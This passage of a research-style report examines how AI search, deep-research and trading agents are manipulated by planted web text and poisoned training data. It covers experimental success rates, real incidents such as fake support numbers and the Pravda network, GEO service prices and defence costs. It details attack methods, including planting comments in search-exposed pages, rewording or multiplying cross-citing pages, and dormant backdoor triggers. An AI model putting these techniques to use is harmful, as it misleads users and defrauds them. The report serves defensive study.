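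|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the product of the other two. According to the paper's abstract, agents retrieved the planted text in 57% to 76% of runs, and it was "cited in 38-51% of the generated reports". The second range is actually how often agents mentioned the invented product in runs where they had retrieved the planted text. Across all reports, they mentioned the product in 22% to 37% and cited the altered page in 34% to 61%. Luo and colleagues repeat the abstract's version in their review, so readers may well see the 38% to 51% range elsewhere.

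OmniThink has the lowest rates in all three columns. It splits the retrieved text into pieces and keeps only the three most relevant for each section of its report, which often removes the planted sentence. Altering three pages per topic instead of one raised the overall mention rates to between 33% and 46%. Altering every page in one Reddit community or similar section of a site raised STORM's rate to 51%, but OmniThink's fell to 20%.

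These figures apply only if the search engine includes the attacker's words in its summary, which a commenter can't ensure. A second test removes this condition by giving the agents whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end. The researchers altered three pages per topic, although the abstract describes this as poisoning an entire Reddit community. The planted text made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved. The agents mentioned the invented product in 30% to 53% of reports when they had encountered the planted text, and in 18% to 31% of all reports. The large amount of other text had little effect because none of the three agents checks for suspicious passages within a page.

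The researchers ran a third test after moderators of a supplements forum reported real attempts of this kind. They took 460 questions from Reddit posts about supplements with little evidence behind them, and tried to make Co-STORM recommend a compound that doesn't exist. These questions varied much more than the reworded ones, and exposure fell to 21.5%. Co-STORM mentioned the compound in 46 reports, or 10%. That is probably a more realistic rate than 31% for an attack on real users, although this test again placed the text in search summaries.

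Suppose, with invented figures, that a comment costs one dollar to place and that users ask an agent 1,000 relevant questions before a moderator deletes the comment. At a mention rate of 30.7%, the attacker changes 307 answers for about a third of a cent each. At 10%, the cost is one cent per changed answer. The real number of questions can't be estimated from the study, because it doesn't measure how long such comments stay up or how soon they appear in search results.

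### Exposure and persuasion

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov conclude that the bottleneck is exposure, not persuasion. The table doesn't obviously support this, because the attack on a single page failed more often after exposure than before it. The conclusion makes more sense given that an attacker can make the planted text more persuasive by rewording it, but better wording doesn't help if the search never returns the page. On the Comcast topic, lengthening the planted text from 8 to 21 words raised Co-STORM's mention rate after exposure from 15% to 100%.

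Exposure also varied much more between tests than the mention rate once exposed. In the main test, the test with full threads and the supplement questions, Co-STORM's exposure rate was 61%, 36% and 22%, while its mention rate once exposed was 51%, 53% and 46%. Exposure reached 61% only because the researchers had watched each agent work and picked the page it used most, and an attacker who guessed the wrong page would get much less exposure.

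The attack can fail at either step, depending on the topic. Muscle-building and weight-loss supplements, two of the original 11 topics, had almost no exposure because hardly any user-generated pages recurred. On cryptocurrency, the agents did retrieve the planted text, but only 0% to 30% of the reports where they did so mentioned the invented coin, compared with 45% to 100% for an invented roadside-assistance company. The researchers suspect that models treat an unknown coin more cautiously than an unknown towing service. However, each topic had only 11 to 33 questions, so some of these percentages are based on just a few reports.

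All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a mention is a modest goal. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, most of them much newer, and counted an attack as successful only if the answer recommended the attacker's product. The study guaranteed exposure by replacing the top one or top three of ten search results with planted ones. Attacks succeeded 13.4% of the time on average, but the rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.4-mini at 0.8%.

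Attacks in those tests succeeded more often when they used several sources. One page made to look like an institution's succeeded 14.2% of the time, three apparently independent pages 24.8%, and three pages that cited one another 37.2%. Repeating a single source didn't help. Someone who wants a model to recommend something may therefore need several different pages to rank well at the same time, which is much harder than adding a comment to one page.

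Luo and colleagues found a similar gap between how often agents read promotional pages and how often they recommended the product. They invented products in 20 categories, wrote honest pages about them and then added three promotional pages for the third-best product in each category. The agents read the promotional pages in every run and cited them in nearly all. They never made the promoted product their top pick when its category had 18 honest pages, and did so in only 6% of runs when it had six.

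A less direct approach worked better. The researchers wrote pages that introduced a made-up measure of quality, on which the promoted product scored highest. With the same number of planted pages, the product became the top pick in 16% of runs against 18 honest pages and 28% against six. The honest pages contradicted the claim that the product was best, but did not mention the new measure.

So the bottleneck depends on what the attacker wants. Someone like the tyre promoter, who might settle for being named among several options, mostly needs exposure. To get the top recommendation from a newer model, the promoter also has to outweigh what honest pages say, which is easier on obscure subjects.

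### Where commercial products get their sources

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov counted citations from OpenAI's and Google's deep-research agents rather than attack any commercial product. Both companies run their agents' searches on their own servers, where outsiders can't intercept them, and the researchers refused to publish poisoned content on the live web. They put the same 176 questions to both agents. User-generated pages made up 623 of the 5,157 citations from Gemini Deep Research (12.1%), but only 3 of the 748 from OpenAI Deep Research (0.4%). Gemini cited 102 such pages for more than one question on the same topic, including a video about cancelling Comcast's service that it cited 19 times.

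These counts don't prove that Gemini's agent is vulnerable or that OpenAI's is safe. OpenAI's agent cites about 4 sources per report and Gemini's about 29, so OpenAI's may read Reddit threads without citing them. Gemini's agent may read a comment and give it no weight. Nearly a third of its citations to user-generated content were to YouTube, where a stranger can leave a comment but can't change the video or its description. It isn't known whether the agent reads the comments.

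AI search products draw heavily on a few websites. According to *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), 25 domains account for 28% to 32% of the citations in ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and 16% in Copilot. However, an attacker has to choose a specific page, and a domain such as Reddit has a huge number of pages.

*Ask Again* (2026) put the same questions to three products repeatedly and measured the overlap in the domains they used, which is the number of domains two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap averaged 0.85 for Perplexity, 0.54 for ChatGPT and 0.38 for Gemini. Perplexity, which usually sends the same search query each time, should therefore have the most predictable sources. The study also found that when the search query was the same, ChatGPT's lists of recommendations were almost as similar when it cited different domains (0.77, where 1 means identical)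 as when it cited the same ones (0.82).

Finding the right page may also be harder than WARP suggests. Its attacker looks for recurring pages by searching Google. But *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compared results for 11,500 queries and found that Google Search, Google's AI Overviews and Gemini used largely different sources. The average overlap, on the same measure as in *Ask Again*, was below 0.2. An attacker who picks targets from ordinary search results will therefore often choose pages that Google's AI products don't use.

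*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) comes closest to a live test. The researchers made up ten harmless things and published three posts about each, one on YouTube and one on each of two Chinese sites, Sohu and CSDN. For a week, they asked ten AI search products three questions a day about each one. Of the 2,100 answers, 680 (32.4%) cited a planted post and 604 (28.8%) repeated a made-up detail. Results varied widely between products, and DeepSeek cited none of the posts.

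These tests used real products reading real pages, which a simulation cannot do. But nobody else had written about the inventions, so the posts had no competition, and the researchers had picked the three sites that worked best in an earlier experiment. The result applies to subjects with almost no other coverage, and is close to an upper limit for crowded subjects such as tyres. Luo and colleagues found no study up to September 2026 that had poisoned a commercial deep-research agent from start to finish.

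### One post for many trading agents

A post that gets into a shared news feed reaches every agent that reads the feed, whereas a search agent might not retrieve a planted page. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) studied agents that trade shares. Their main agent, built on GPT-4o-mini, received market data and news about one of 15 American companies and decided whether to buy, sell or hold. The attacker could only post text in public.

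False or misleading market information changed the agent's decision 62% of the time, compared with 14% for text that tried to give the agent new instructions. Without any planted text, none of 150 repeated decisions changed. Two false reports of about 30 words each changed its decision every time for all 15 companies. The agent seemed to respond to signs of credibility, since removing the named source or the urgent tone from one of these reports cut its success from 100% to 0%. The strongest reports still changed the decision every time when mixed with 240 other headlines.

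Better models gave only partial protection. GPT-5 changed its decision in 45% of trials with five of the strongest attacks. When Wang and Saxena presented false reports as ordinary headlines to four models from three companies, between 46% and 72% of decisions changed. They chose reports that had worked well on their main agent, so a typical false report would probably change fewer decisions.

The attacker's cost per changed decision depends on how many agents read the same feed. Writing a post with a language model costs less than a cent, however many agents see it. If 1,000 agents saw it and 46% changed their decisions, the attacker would pay about 0.002 cents per changed decision. In simulated trading, where each agent had $20,000 to spend, including borrowed money, a false report made each agent place about $16,000 of trades in the direction the attacker wanted.

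The study put the false reports straight into the agent's news, so it assumes that a real feed would pick up a stranger's post. It also doesn't measure how many agents share a feed. The success rate varied with the agent's settings, and in one test it was 28% under cautious settings and 70% under aggressive ones. Each report works on only one company, because the agents mostly ignored news about a different one.

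Changing the trades doesn't by itself earn the attacker anything. Wang and Saxena roughly estimate that someone who traded ahead of the agents could make about 10 dollars per agent, or 10,000 dollars from 1,000 of them. Trading ahead takes capital and a brokerage account, and regulators already treat it as market manipulation. The expected penalty is therefore likely to be much higher than for a fake restaurant tip, and the account links the trades to the attacker.

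## What has been seen in deployed systems, and what manipulation sells for

Researchers rarely plant false text on the live web, because it could mislead real people. Journalists, fraudsters and propagandists have done it anyway, and some companies openly sell it as a service. In almost every known case, the text seems to have reached the model through retrieval.

### A hot-dog ranking and a wristband that doesn't exist

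In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, spent 20 minutes writing an article for a personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews in Google's search results were repeating the ranking, though Claude "wasn't fooled", according to an account quoted by the security writer Schneier (2026) in *Poisoning AI Training Data*. Some answers noted that the article might be a joke. After Germain added a line saying it was not satire, the chatbots seemed to treat the article more seriously for a while.

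The chatbots almost certainly found the article by searching the web, not through poisoned training data as Schneier's title suggests. No developer collects a page, filters it, trains on it and releases the new model within a day.

Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's figures show practically no searches for the topic. That made it easy to dominate, but it also meant that there were hardly any answers to change. The effect may not have lasted long either. A reader commenting under Schneier's post on 25 February had put the question to Grok, xAI's chatbot, which called Germain a "self-proclaimed" champion and explained that the article was deliberately fake. By then there was press coverage of the stunt for a chatbot to find. (In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says that the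 experiment began with a tip about manipulating AI tools.)

China Central Television, the state broadcaster, showed a similar trick in a product category where real brands compete. Its consumer-rights gala on 15 March 2026 featured the Apollo-9, a fictitious smart wristband with "quantum entanglement sensing". China Media Project, which studies the Chinese media, reports that an industry insider staged the demonstration for the broadcaster in one afternoon, using software sold openly on a shopping site. According to *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026), two mainstream AI models began recommending the wristband within hours after the insider's software received more than a dozen promotional articles. China Media Project says several platforms were recommending it three days later.

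Jungco (2026) reports in *China Probe* that two chatbots, when asked to recommend smart health bracelets, both put the Apollo-9 among their top choices. This is stronger evidence than the hot-dog ranking, because plenty of honest pages discuss smart bracelets. And since the product didn't exist, the articles must have caused the recommendation. But the broadcast didn't name the chatbots, and none of these accounts says how many questions were asked or how many answers left out the Apollo-9. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, promotional pages never won the top recommendation against 18 honest pages, so the broadcast may well have shown one of the more successful attempts.

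The developers' replies don't settle whether the articles influenced their chatbots. ByteDance said such systems had not affected its chatbot, Doubao. Alibaba said its Qwen model's core reasoning was unaffected, which leaves open whether Qwen used the articles and treated them as true. The broadcaster also had a reason to make the danger look real. China Media Project describes the segment as part of an official campaign against "AI poisoning", in which party publications had been warning about hostile forces for months.

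### Fake support numbers

Fraudsters have adapted an old search-engine trick to AI assistants. They post a false customer-service number for a well-known company in many places so that assistants will give it to people seeking help. Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning* describes a Las Vegas property developer who asked Google's AI for a cruise line's number to book a shuttle. The person who answered knew the pickup point and quoted accurate prices, so the developer gave a card number, and found fraudulent charges the next morning. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), an entry in a register of AI incidents, says that other victims have lost money. According to Gizmodo, the security company Aurascape was reporting false numbers in both Perplexity and AI Overviews by late 2025.

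The largest reported campaign is called Dark Sourcery. Press accounts of it are based on a September 2026 report by three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) names the three, and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026), in Russian, links to the report on Vigilance's website. The researchers built a system that detected attacks on 374 brands, including Lufthansa, Delta, Airbnb and Wells Fargo. The fraudsters fill the web with posts, PDF files, reviews and imitation support pages. Thousands of new posts appear every day, some on government and university sites. Callers reach a professional-sounding call centre, which charges far more than the official fee or asks for card details.

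The figure of 374 is the number of brands that fraudsters have attacked. It doesn't measure how often an assistant gives out a false number. NEWSru.co.il writes only that ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews may do so "in some cases". Without an exposure rate or the number of people asking, nobody can work out the fraudsters' cost per changed answer.

It is easier to guess what each changed answer earns them. Suppose one in 50 people who get a false phone number calls it and loses 300 dollars (both figures are invented). Each changed answer is then worth 6 dollars to the fraudster. The tyre promoter, who sells one set per 200 changed answers and makes 20 dollars on it, earns 10 cents per answer. The fraudster can therefore afford to spend 60 times as much per answer, and can keep posting after most of the posts have failed or disappeared.

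Removing the posts doesn't end their effect at once. Globes reports that the assistants continue to draw on archived copies after a site takes a post down, and it calls individual takedowns futile. That probably goes too far, since a post that lasts a week presumably reaches fewer people than one that lasts a year. But OpenAI acknowledges a delay in TechSpot's *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers*, saying that some pages with a false cruise-line number had gone offline and that its systems can take time to catch up.

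Other fraudsters also choose carefully which questions to target. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* describes false phone numbers for Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App, aimed at people trying to report a fraud. These people are in a hurry and expect to be asked about their accounts. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports that Ask Silver, a service that checks suspected scams, found fake shops in ChatGPT's answers.

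### What a GEO package costs

Chinese sellers of generative engine optimization advertise their prices on ordinary shopping sites such as Taobao and JD.com. China Media Project, citing the magazine Sixth Tone, reports prices of 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765) for three months. The personal website aritang, a weaker source, gives lower prices in its summary of the television investigation. Caixin Global, a business publication, describes a more expensive service for listed companies that want to shape what investors hear about their results.

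| What the customer buys | Price in yuan | What the seller promises |
|---|---|---|
| The software used for the Apollo-9 | 39.9 | Automatic writing and posting |
| Small packages and annual contracts | 299 to 6,600 | A top-three place, for the largest |
| Three-month subscriptions | 3,600 to 32,800 | Promotion in AI answers |
| Answers about a company's earnings | About 50,000 a quarter | 80% to 90% of investors who ask see the preferred version |

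Clients seem to pay mostly for continuing work. For the earnings service, the seller records the assistants' current answers to investors, then writes material promoting the client's version and places it on platforms the assistants draw on. Some clients want to bury bad news, and others want to damage a competitor. One operator quoted on the personal website says the firm has to publish new material constantly because the AI systems change every week. If that is right, the effect fades soon after the client stops paying.

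For the tyre promoter, the cheapest three-month subscription costs as much as the profit on 26 sets of tyres. If one in 200 changed answers leads to a sale, the promoter has to change 5,200 answers to break even, or about 48,000 with the most expensive subscription. A dealer in a single town would struggle to find that many people asking about tyres, though a national brand might not.

The sellers' promises deserve some suspicion. One seller told the broadcaster that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a place in the top three on any AI platform. It controls none of those platforms, though it could meet the guarantee cheaply by picking questions that nobody else competes for. If four tyre brands buy the guarantee for the same question, at least one won't get the place it paid for. The seller seemed to understand this. According to China Media Project, it remarked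 that clients poison AI answers themselves while hoping that their competitors won't.

Estimates of the whole Chinese GEO market in 2025 differ by a factor of nearly 12. Jungco cites research, reported by the South China Morning Post, that puts it at about 250 million yuan, or 36 million dollars. Another figure in circulation is 2.9 billion yuan. At advertised prices, a year's subscription costs between 14,400 and 131,200 yuan, so the lower estimate implies between 1,900 and 17,000 year-round clients, and the higher one between 22,000 and 200,000. Either number is plausible in a country of China's size, so the prices don't show which estimate is right. Caixin Global quotes a forecast that the world market will grow by 33% a year to 7.3 billion dollars in 2031, which implies about 1.3 billion in 2025 if growth is steady. China's share would then be either 3% or about a third. The estimates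 may differ because they define GEO differently. A total that includes ordinary marketing work sold under the new label would be far larger than one limited to specialist firms. Much GEO work is honest, so neither figure measures spending on manipulation alone.

### Accounts and comments in bulk

Someone who wants to post on many sites needs accounts, and most large platforms send a code to a phone number before opening an account. Vendors with racks of SIM cards receive these codes and sell them. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index of the daily price of these verifications for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the averages for the year to July 2025.

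Verifying an account costs very little almost everywhere. The average price was 8 cents in Russia, 10 in Britain and 26 in the United States, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buying one requires photo identification. The worldwide average was 10 cents for X and Instagram, 11 for TikTok and LinkedIn, and 12 for Amazon.

When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Many platforms recognise and block the cheap virtual numbers that some vendors use. If a buyer pays 26 cents per attempt and gets no refunds, a verified account costs about $1.24 from the first vendor and 29 cents from the second.

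If a platform hides where an account was registered, high verification prices in Japan don't protect its Japanese users, because a buyer can register the account in Russia instead. WhatsApp and Telegram show the phone number, so a foreign account stands out. The researchers looked at the 30 days before 61 national elections and found that the price of verifying an account in the country about to vote rose by 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. They found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. They suspect influence operations, which would fit the pattern, but the prices don't identify the buyers.

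An attacker can also buy the comments ready-made. The university's article cites a 2022 study in which ten euros, then just over ten dollars, bought about 200 fake comments on a social media post, or 5 cents each. At that price, the roughly 6,300 comments that it might take to get 250 poisoned documents into a corpus would cost 315 dollars instead of 63. Comments on scattered websites could cost more than comments under a social media post, because the poster has to deal with each site separately. Even at ten times the price, the total would be 3,150 dollars, which a small business could afford.

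### How much the Pravda network achieves

The Pravda network of pro-Kremlin websites is the best-known case of suspected propaganda aimed at language models. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, concluded that the network's content was probably written more for AI systems than for human readers, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). The practice has since become known as "LLM grooming".

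A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten chatbots, which it had tested on 15 false stories spread by the network (AI Incident Database, *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda*, 2025). The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. At the time, the network had 150 domains and had published about 3.6 million articles.

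A second audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less. It covered 13 questions, each put to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok four times from Manchester and four times from Bern in April 2025. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers did both, using a Pravda link to support the false claim.

The differences between questions are more informative than the average. Three of the 13 questions concerned well-known falsehoods that large news outlets had debunked, and none of the 96 answers to them cited Pravda. Another five came from NewsGuard's audit and produced 14 citations in 160 answers. The other five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, for example about laboratories in Armenia, and produced 20 citations in 160 answers. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite the network when they can find nothing better, and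 that there is little evidence of successful grooming.

They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its scoring rules, for choosing obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for mixing up answers that repeat a claim with answers that flag it as false. The first two complaints seem fair. The third is harder to reconcile with NewsGuard's separate figure for debunked answers, unless NewsGuard misclassified individual answers.

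The second audit also has weaknesses. Asking the same 13 questions 32 times gives a precise result for those questions but is weak evidence about others. The audit took place more than six weeks after NewsGuard's report, so the companies had time to block the sites the report had publicized. And its two explanations can both be true. A propagandist who floods an obscure subject with false stories is exploiting a gap in coverage, which explains why the method works there. The researchers note that people can create such gaps deliberately.

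Together, the audits suggest that the network can influence answers to narrow questions, but few people ask these, which limits its reach. The gaps may be wider in some languages than in others, since the assistants tested before the Latvian election cited sources linked to hostile states far more often in Russian than in Latvian. Neither audit compares the chatbots with versions that never saw the network's pages. A chatbot may also pick up the same story elsewhere or agree with the question, so the 33.5% is an upper limit on what the network caused in that test.

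Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a more recent campaign, in which a website that claimed to belong to an American think tank published more than half a million words in nine days, including 73 reports in two days. Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute found that an advertising firm had built the site, and that the Israeli government had paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. If all that money had gone into the site's hundred or so reports, each would have cost almost 10,000 dollars, whereas Alber and colleagues generated their false medical articles for a quarter of a cent each. The amount a client pays is therefore a poor guide to the cost of producing text, though this contract may well have covered other work.

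The column doesn't report whether any chatbot's answers changed. A government that pays for persuasion often can't tell whether it worked, and the people it pays have a strong incentive to count words and pages instead. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* describes a related incentive in Russia, where those running disinformation campaigns exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

### Saboteurs

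Poison Fountain, the service that feeds faulty code and text to crawlers, started in January 2026. Its stated aim is "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). A source told The Register that the people behind it work for large American AI companies. The source called the service a weapon for a time when regulation can no longer stop AI.

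Nobody has publicly shown that it has damaged a trained model. Landymore wrote in its first week that it was unclear how many websites would join and whether AI companies could filter out the poisoned text. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues later searched six months of Common Crawl data and found 14 of the project's documents. If general damage depends on the share of poisoned text, as Halder and colleagues argue, 14 documents among billions would have no measurable effect. The AI companies' own crawlers may have collected far more, but developers could filter those documents out or fail to notice a slight loss of quality.

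Examples of successful sabotage are so scarce that writers on the subject have to include research studies and systems other than large language models. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for an Israeli security institute, presents four prominent real-world cases: Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that users taught to misbehave by talking to it; the Pravda network; research on Wikipedia and LAION by Carlini and colleagues, who never edited Wikipedia; and a 2018 research study on dosing a blood thinner. Only the Tay and Pravda cases happened outside research, and only Pravda involves a large language model.

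### Why feasible attacks may stay rare

If a few hundred dollars can poison a corpus, we would expect to see more victims. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley raised the same puzzle about internet crime in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, asking why most internet users get through a year unharmed even though most people have weak passwords and careless habits.

The usual way of thinking treats security as a chain that breaks at its weakest link. That is right for an attacker who has picked one victim and can look for that person's weakest point. Someone who attacks a million people at once can't study each of them, and faces their combined defences instead. Most attempts fail, and the successes have to pay for all of them:

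average gain per attempt > cost per attempt

An attack can lose money even when there are many profitable targets, because the average return includes the failed attempts. Florêncio and Herley give the example of a bank account that opens to anyone who knows the name of the owner's dog. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finding out a dog's name costs one dollar, that one account in a thousand opens this way and that each yields 200 dollars. Trying a million people costs a million dollars and brings in 200,000. An attacker who knew in advance which thousand accounts would open could collect the same 200,000 for 1,000 dollars, but nobody knows this in advance.

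To poison a pretraining corpus for profit, a tyre promoter might pay for thousands of comments, most of which filtering removes. The rest may reach one developer's model and not another's, and clean instruction tuning may remove most of their effect. The model also appears months later, when the promoter may be selling something else. Experiments show that each step can succeed in a particular case, but the promoter also has to pay for the attempts that fail.

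The promoter can instead publish text for an assistant to find through search. This can work within a day, and the promoter can check the result by asking the assistant a question. A seller with a limited budget would choose retrieval even if poisoning the training corpus would make a small profit.

The argument also fits the attacks that do occur. Scammers who plant fake support numbers earn a lot per changed answer, people ask for support numbers every day in nearly the same words, and a call centre built for one airline can be reused for another. The hot-dog ranking has none of these advantages, and nobody has turned it into a business.

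Florêncio and Herley's argument has two limits here. They wrote about attackers who need a profit, while a state may accept a loss for years and a saboteur doesn't measure success in money. They also wrote before language models could produce text for almost nothing. The software for the Apollo-9 cost about the price of a sandwich. A cheaper attempt lowers the average gain an attacker needs, so some attacks that used to lose money may now be profitable.

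### Attacks that nobody sees

Poisoning during training may be common but undetected. Hershkovitz warns that planted behaviour can lie dormant until a crisis or a trigger brings it out, and that audits of finished models are expensive and can miss small distortions. The experiments support this warning about backdoors. Souly and colleagues' poisoned Pythia model scored the same as the clean one on standard tests, and nobody can try every possible trigger. The lack of known cases is therefore very weak evidence that no backdoors exist.

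For attacks without a trigger, the explanation is less convincing. A seller has to change many answers to earn anything, and each is visible to the person who asked. The seller's client will want to see them too. Putting a brand permanently into a model's weights would be a valuable service, but the Chinese sellers promise results through constant publishing, which suggests that they can only influence retrieval. A small shift in a model's preferences could still go unnoticed, because outsiders have no clean copy of the model to compare it with. In the brand experiment by Graf and colleagues, the larger models shifted by only 1 to 3 percentage points after tuning, an effect that would be hard to notice and hard to sell.

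Carlini and colleagues searched image datasets for malicious changes and found none, but Chen, Saba and colleagues found fraudulent web addresses in code written by every model they tested. Scammers probably planted those addresses in training data, and if they did, training data had been poisoned for some time before anybody measured it. That would also fit Florêncio and Herley's argument, since a single victim lost about $2,500 and the false documentation could catch every programmer who asked for a similar script. So both explanations are probably partly right. High-value fraud has got into training data largely unnoticed, while people doing cheap promotion still target retrieval because it pays better.

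The known cases are a skewed sample. A journalist whose fake article fools no chatbot has nothing to report, so journalists pick subjects without competition. Aurascape sells AI security, and the Dark Sourcery researchers built a detection system and say they are working to close the gap they describe, so both benefit when the problem looks large. GEO sellers boast to attract clients. These incentives make attacks look more successful than they usually are. Retrieval attacks also leave citations that an investigator can follow, whereas text in a model's weights has no visible source, so the known cases would over-represent retrieval attacks even if attacks through training data were equally common.

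Cases also go unnoticed or uncounted for other reasons. A customer who pays an inflated fee to a false airline office may never realise it, and the companies have little interest in keeping count. According to Globes, most of the brands the researchers contacted replied that nobody had broken into their systems and that the matter was not their responsibility. Google classed the report as outside the scope of its bug bounty programme. OpenAI closed it as "not reproducible", because a model's answers vary from one query to the next. Few attacks through retrieval would meet that standard, since most work only some of the time.

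## What defences cost and how much they stop

Anyone who handles text on its way to a model, from the owner of a comment box to the company that runs the assistant, can try to stop poison. Each defence has drawbacks, such as using computing or staff time, or throwing out honest text with the poison. Researchers have measured some of these drawbacks, though mostly against attackers who did not try to get around the defence.

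### Checking images and delaying snapshots

A content hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. If a dataset's maker publishes hashes of the original pictures, people who download the dataset can discard every picture that no longer matches. Carlini and colleagues call this perfect protection against someone who buys an expired domain and swaps the pictures. Publishing the hashes costs the maker very little, but downloaders also lose pictures that changed for innocent reasons, such as a website resizing them.

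Of the 3.3 million pictures in the 2018 CC-3M dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched the originals. A strict check would therefore discard 1.8 million live pictures to stop an attacker who could control at least 2,600 with 1,000 dollars. The dataset would lose up to about 700 pictures for each one the attacker could have replaced. A new dataset would lose fewer, because its pictures have had less time to change.

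A looser kind of hash ignores small changes and would keep many of these pictures, but attackers can make poisoned images that fool it. Hashes also only help if someone checks them. Two older datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, came with hashes, but Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download programs for each and found only one per dataset that could check them. They have since added an optional check to the main program for downloading large datasets. Hashes still don't stop an attacker who puts poisoned images online before the dataset's maker collects and hashes them.

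Wikipedia needs a different defence, because the attacker's edit is in the article when the snapshot program copies it. The program could copy articles in random order, so that nobody can time an edit. Editors take an average of 2.5 hours to detect vandalism, so if the copying took 24 hours, about 90% of bad edits (1 − 2.5/24) would miss the snapshot. The other 10% would get in, which is more than the 6.5% that the same researchers estimated for well-timed edits with no defence. But the 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate, and a few long-lived edits pull up the 2.5-hour average, so we can't use the two figures to work out how much random order would help.

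Wikipedia could also copy each article, hold the copy for a day and then apply any corrections that trusted editors made during that day. Carlini and colleagues estimate that extending the time for corrections from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, would pay for the engineering, and developers would get each twice-monthly snapshot a day late. Attackers could respond by choosing neglected articles or languages with few moderators, or by repeating the edit from new accounts. Neither defence affects text that editors accept, such as the sourced facts about animal welfare that volunteers added.

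### Removing or rewriting comments

Graf and colleagues propose several defences against planted comments but have tested none of them. The most direct is to have the developer's extraction program remove comments or filter them separately from the rest of the page. This would block planted comments wherever the program recognises the comment software. Only 3.4% of the crawled pages had such software, so most of the corpus would stay the same. Most of the lost text would come from forums, where the posts are the whole content of the page.

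A developer could instead give less weight to pages that let people post without an account. These are 23% of pages with comments, or about 0.8% of all pages, by Graf and colleagues' count. Attackers could move to the other 77% and pay for accounts. If each of the 6,300 comments in the earlier estimate needed its own 26-cent account, the cost of 250 poisoned documents would rise from 63 dollars to about 1,700. The real increase would probably be much smaller, since one account can post many comments and a small site may ask only for an email address.

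Another proposal is to compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as risky. This would also flag honest comments, and it wouldn't work for pages with no earlier copy. About a third of the addresses in a recent Common Crawl archive were new to Common Crawl.

Website owners could require accounts, flag repetitive comments and limit how fast people can post. WordPress runs 79% of the pages that Graf and colleagues found open to posting without an account, so a change to its default settings could reach most of them. Owners who want anonymous comments could still switch them back on.

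Graf and colleagues tested only one defence against planted comments, which was rewriting the text. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite about 260 to 310 poisoned documents of each type in the style of Wikipedia. Random characters survived in 1.2% of documents and exact repetition of the prompt in 1.0%. Harmful answers survived in 70%, but the trigger meant to set them off survived in only 6.7%, so that backdoor would be mostly useless. Developers who already rewrite web text to improve their training data would get any protection at no extra cost.

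Claims that one company is better than another survived rewriting in 65.3% of documents, but their question-and-answer layout survived in only 34.3%. Losing the layout may weaken planted preferences further, because unlabelled claims had no effect on the largest model after tuning in the same study, though the researchers trained no model on the rewritten text. An attacker who expects rewriting would write fluent prose and choose an ordinary word or name as the trigger.

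### Filtering a corpus by subject

The clearest figures on the resources needed to filter a whole pretraining corpus come from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The filter was built to keep a model from learning about dangerous biology, so it screens documents by subject and doesn't try to detect poison. It first checks each document for a list of technical terms. About 92% of documents contain too few of these terms to need further checks. A small classifier then selects which of the rest to remove.

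The classifier used 0.83% as much compute as training the model. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors, or 2,880 processor-hours. At one to two dollars an hour, the rate implied by Muhamed and colleagues' estimate, filtering the 550-billion-token corpus would cost about $2,900 to $5,800. If the cost grows in proportion to the number of tokens, filtering 20 trillion would cost roughly $105,000 to $210,000.

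Good training examples for a filter may cost more than the computing. The set of biology texts and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues relied on cost more than $200,000 to make. A filter for poisoned data would need real examples of it, and few exist.

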